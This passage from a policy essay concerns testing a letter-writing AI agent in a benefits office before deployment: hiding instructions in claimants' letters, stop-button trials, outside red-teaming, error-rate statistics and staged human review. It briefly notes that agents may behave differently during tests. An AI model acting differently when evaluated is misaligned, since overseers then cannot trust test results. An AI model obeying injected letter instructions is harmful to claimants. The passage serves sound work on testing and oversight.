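| Does it read text from outsiders? **Yes, claimants' letters** | Hide instructions in 300 varied letters | The agent follows none of them | A new source of documents |
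| Can staff undo its actions? **No, they can't recall a letter** | Press the stop button during a batch of 500 | No letter leaves more than a minute later | Larger batches or faster sending |
| Could it do anything else with this access? **Unknown** | Have outside testers explore for two weeks with the best scaffold they can build | They find no harmful action, or a control blocks each one they find | An incident involving a similar agent elsewhere |

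Every row needs another check when a new model is introduced, even the one for the read-only account, because a more capable model might find a way around that restriction.

Suppose 9 of the 600 letters in the second test mention irrelevant medical details, so the agent fails. The office could rewrite the instructions and test again on new files, or it could stop giving the agent medical notes. Withholding the notes would remove the risk more reliably, but it would also prevent the agent from explaining decisions that depend on them.

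Even if the agent passes the first test with no errors in 3,000 cases, the upper limit on its error rate is still 0.1%, or 20 misdirected letters a month. Lowering that limit to two letters a month would take about 30,000 error-free cases. A simple program that compares the address on each letter with the address in the file would be cheaper and would catch many of the errors. But if the agent mixes up two claimants' files, the address could match the wrong file, so the program should also check the claim number.

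The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners would probably object to the whole project, because they advise using agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *Careful adoption of agentic AI* (2026) repeats this advice. Medical notes would still be sensitive even if an agent passed six tests, so an office that followed the advice could start with letters whose only personal details are a name and address, such as notices of new opening hours.

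### Who would run the tests

Few benefits offices employ anyone who could carry out the last test in the table, and a department that rents a model can't inspect its inner workings. But several of the other tests need only ordinary access. City Developments, a Singapore property company, had the consultancy Knovel test whether an internal agent would reveal information to employees who weren't allowed to see it. Knovel used seven user accounts and four subject areas, asked increasingly indirect questions about areas that an account couldn't access, and compared the answers with those that authorised users received. A central government team like the one Khoo and colleagues propose could run such tests for many departments. It would probably still need outside help to search for emergent capabilities, which takes rarer skills.

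Vendors may refuse to share results or allow tests. A trigger form can treat a refusal as an unknown answer and limit what the agent may do. IMDA suggests looking for another supplier, building the system in-house, or restricting the agent's access to sensitive data. MSD confines vendors' agents to their own platforms by default, so it doesn't have to trust tests the vendors ran elsewhere. These responses work less well if a department has only one realistic supplier and a minister has already announced the project. The department is then more likely to get an exception to the rule than a safer agent.

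### Too many tests

If every unknown answer required a test, harmless projects would wait behind dangerous ones. Suppose 50 of 1,000 projects have a serious hidden risk, and the form flags 90% of those and 20% of the rest. The form would trigger 235 tests, 45 on projects with such a risk and 190 on projects without one. A team that can run 100 tests a year would need more than two years. If better questions cut the false alarm rate to 5%, the team would have about 93 tests and could finish them within a year.

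A short first form can help organisations decide which systems need a full assessment. The draft of ISO/IEC 42005 describes this kind of screening, and *ISO/IEC 42005:2025*, a summary by the law firm CMS, confirms that the published standard encourages it. The draft also allows organisations to reuse earlier assessments, so ten offices with the same letter-writing agent and permissions might share most of the tests.

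Khoo and colleagues reduce the work by setting minimum ratings for impact and likelihood. In their hypothetical research assistant, this cuts 38 applicable risks to 10, which require 17 safeguards. But a risk must rate at least 3 out of 5 for impact and 4 out of 5 for likelihood, so a catastrophic risk with a likelihood of 3 would drop off the list. This handles unknown capabilities poorly, because nobody can give them a sensible likelihood. Requiring a test for any risk with the highest impact rating would fix this but add some work.

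### When an agent passes

The most serious objection is that tests can give false assurance, and a misleading certificate can do more harm than an acknowledged lack of evidence. Agents may behave differently during tests. According to the joint guidance, existing tests can also be sensitive to small changes in wording and only partly reflect real conditions. Repeated attempts increase the risk of false assurance. An agent with an error rate of 0.1% has a 5% chance of completing 3,000 cases without a mistake. If a vendor submits five versions with that error rate, and each is tested on new cases, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.95⁵, or about 23%. The form should therefore require the results of every attempt, including failures.

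It also helps to give an agent only a little more autonomy when it passes a test. The joint guidance recommends increasing an agent's autonomy gradually and reducing it after failures. The benefits office could have a person approve every letter in the first month, then check a random sample. But officials who know that the agent has passed may approve its letters without really reading them. IMDA suggests tracking how often reviewers overrule an agent and how quickly they respond. If they rarely overrule it, the reviewers could be careless or the agent could be good. The office could find out which by adding some letters with known errors to the queue and counting how many the reviewers catch.
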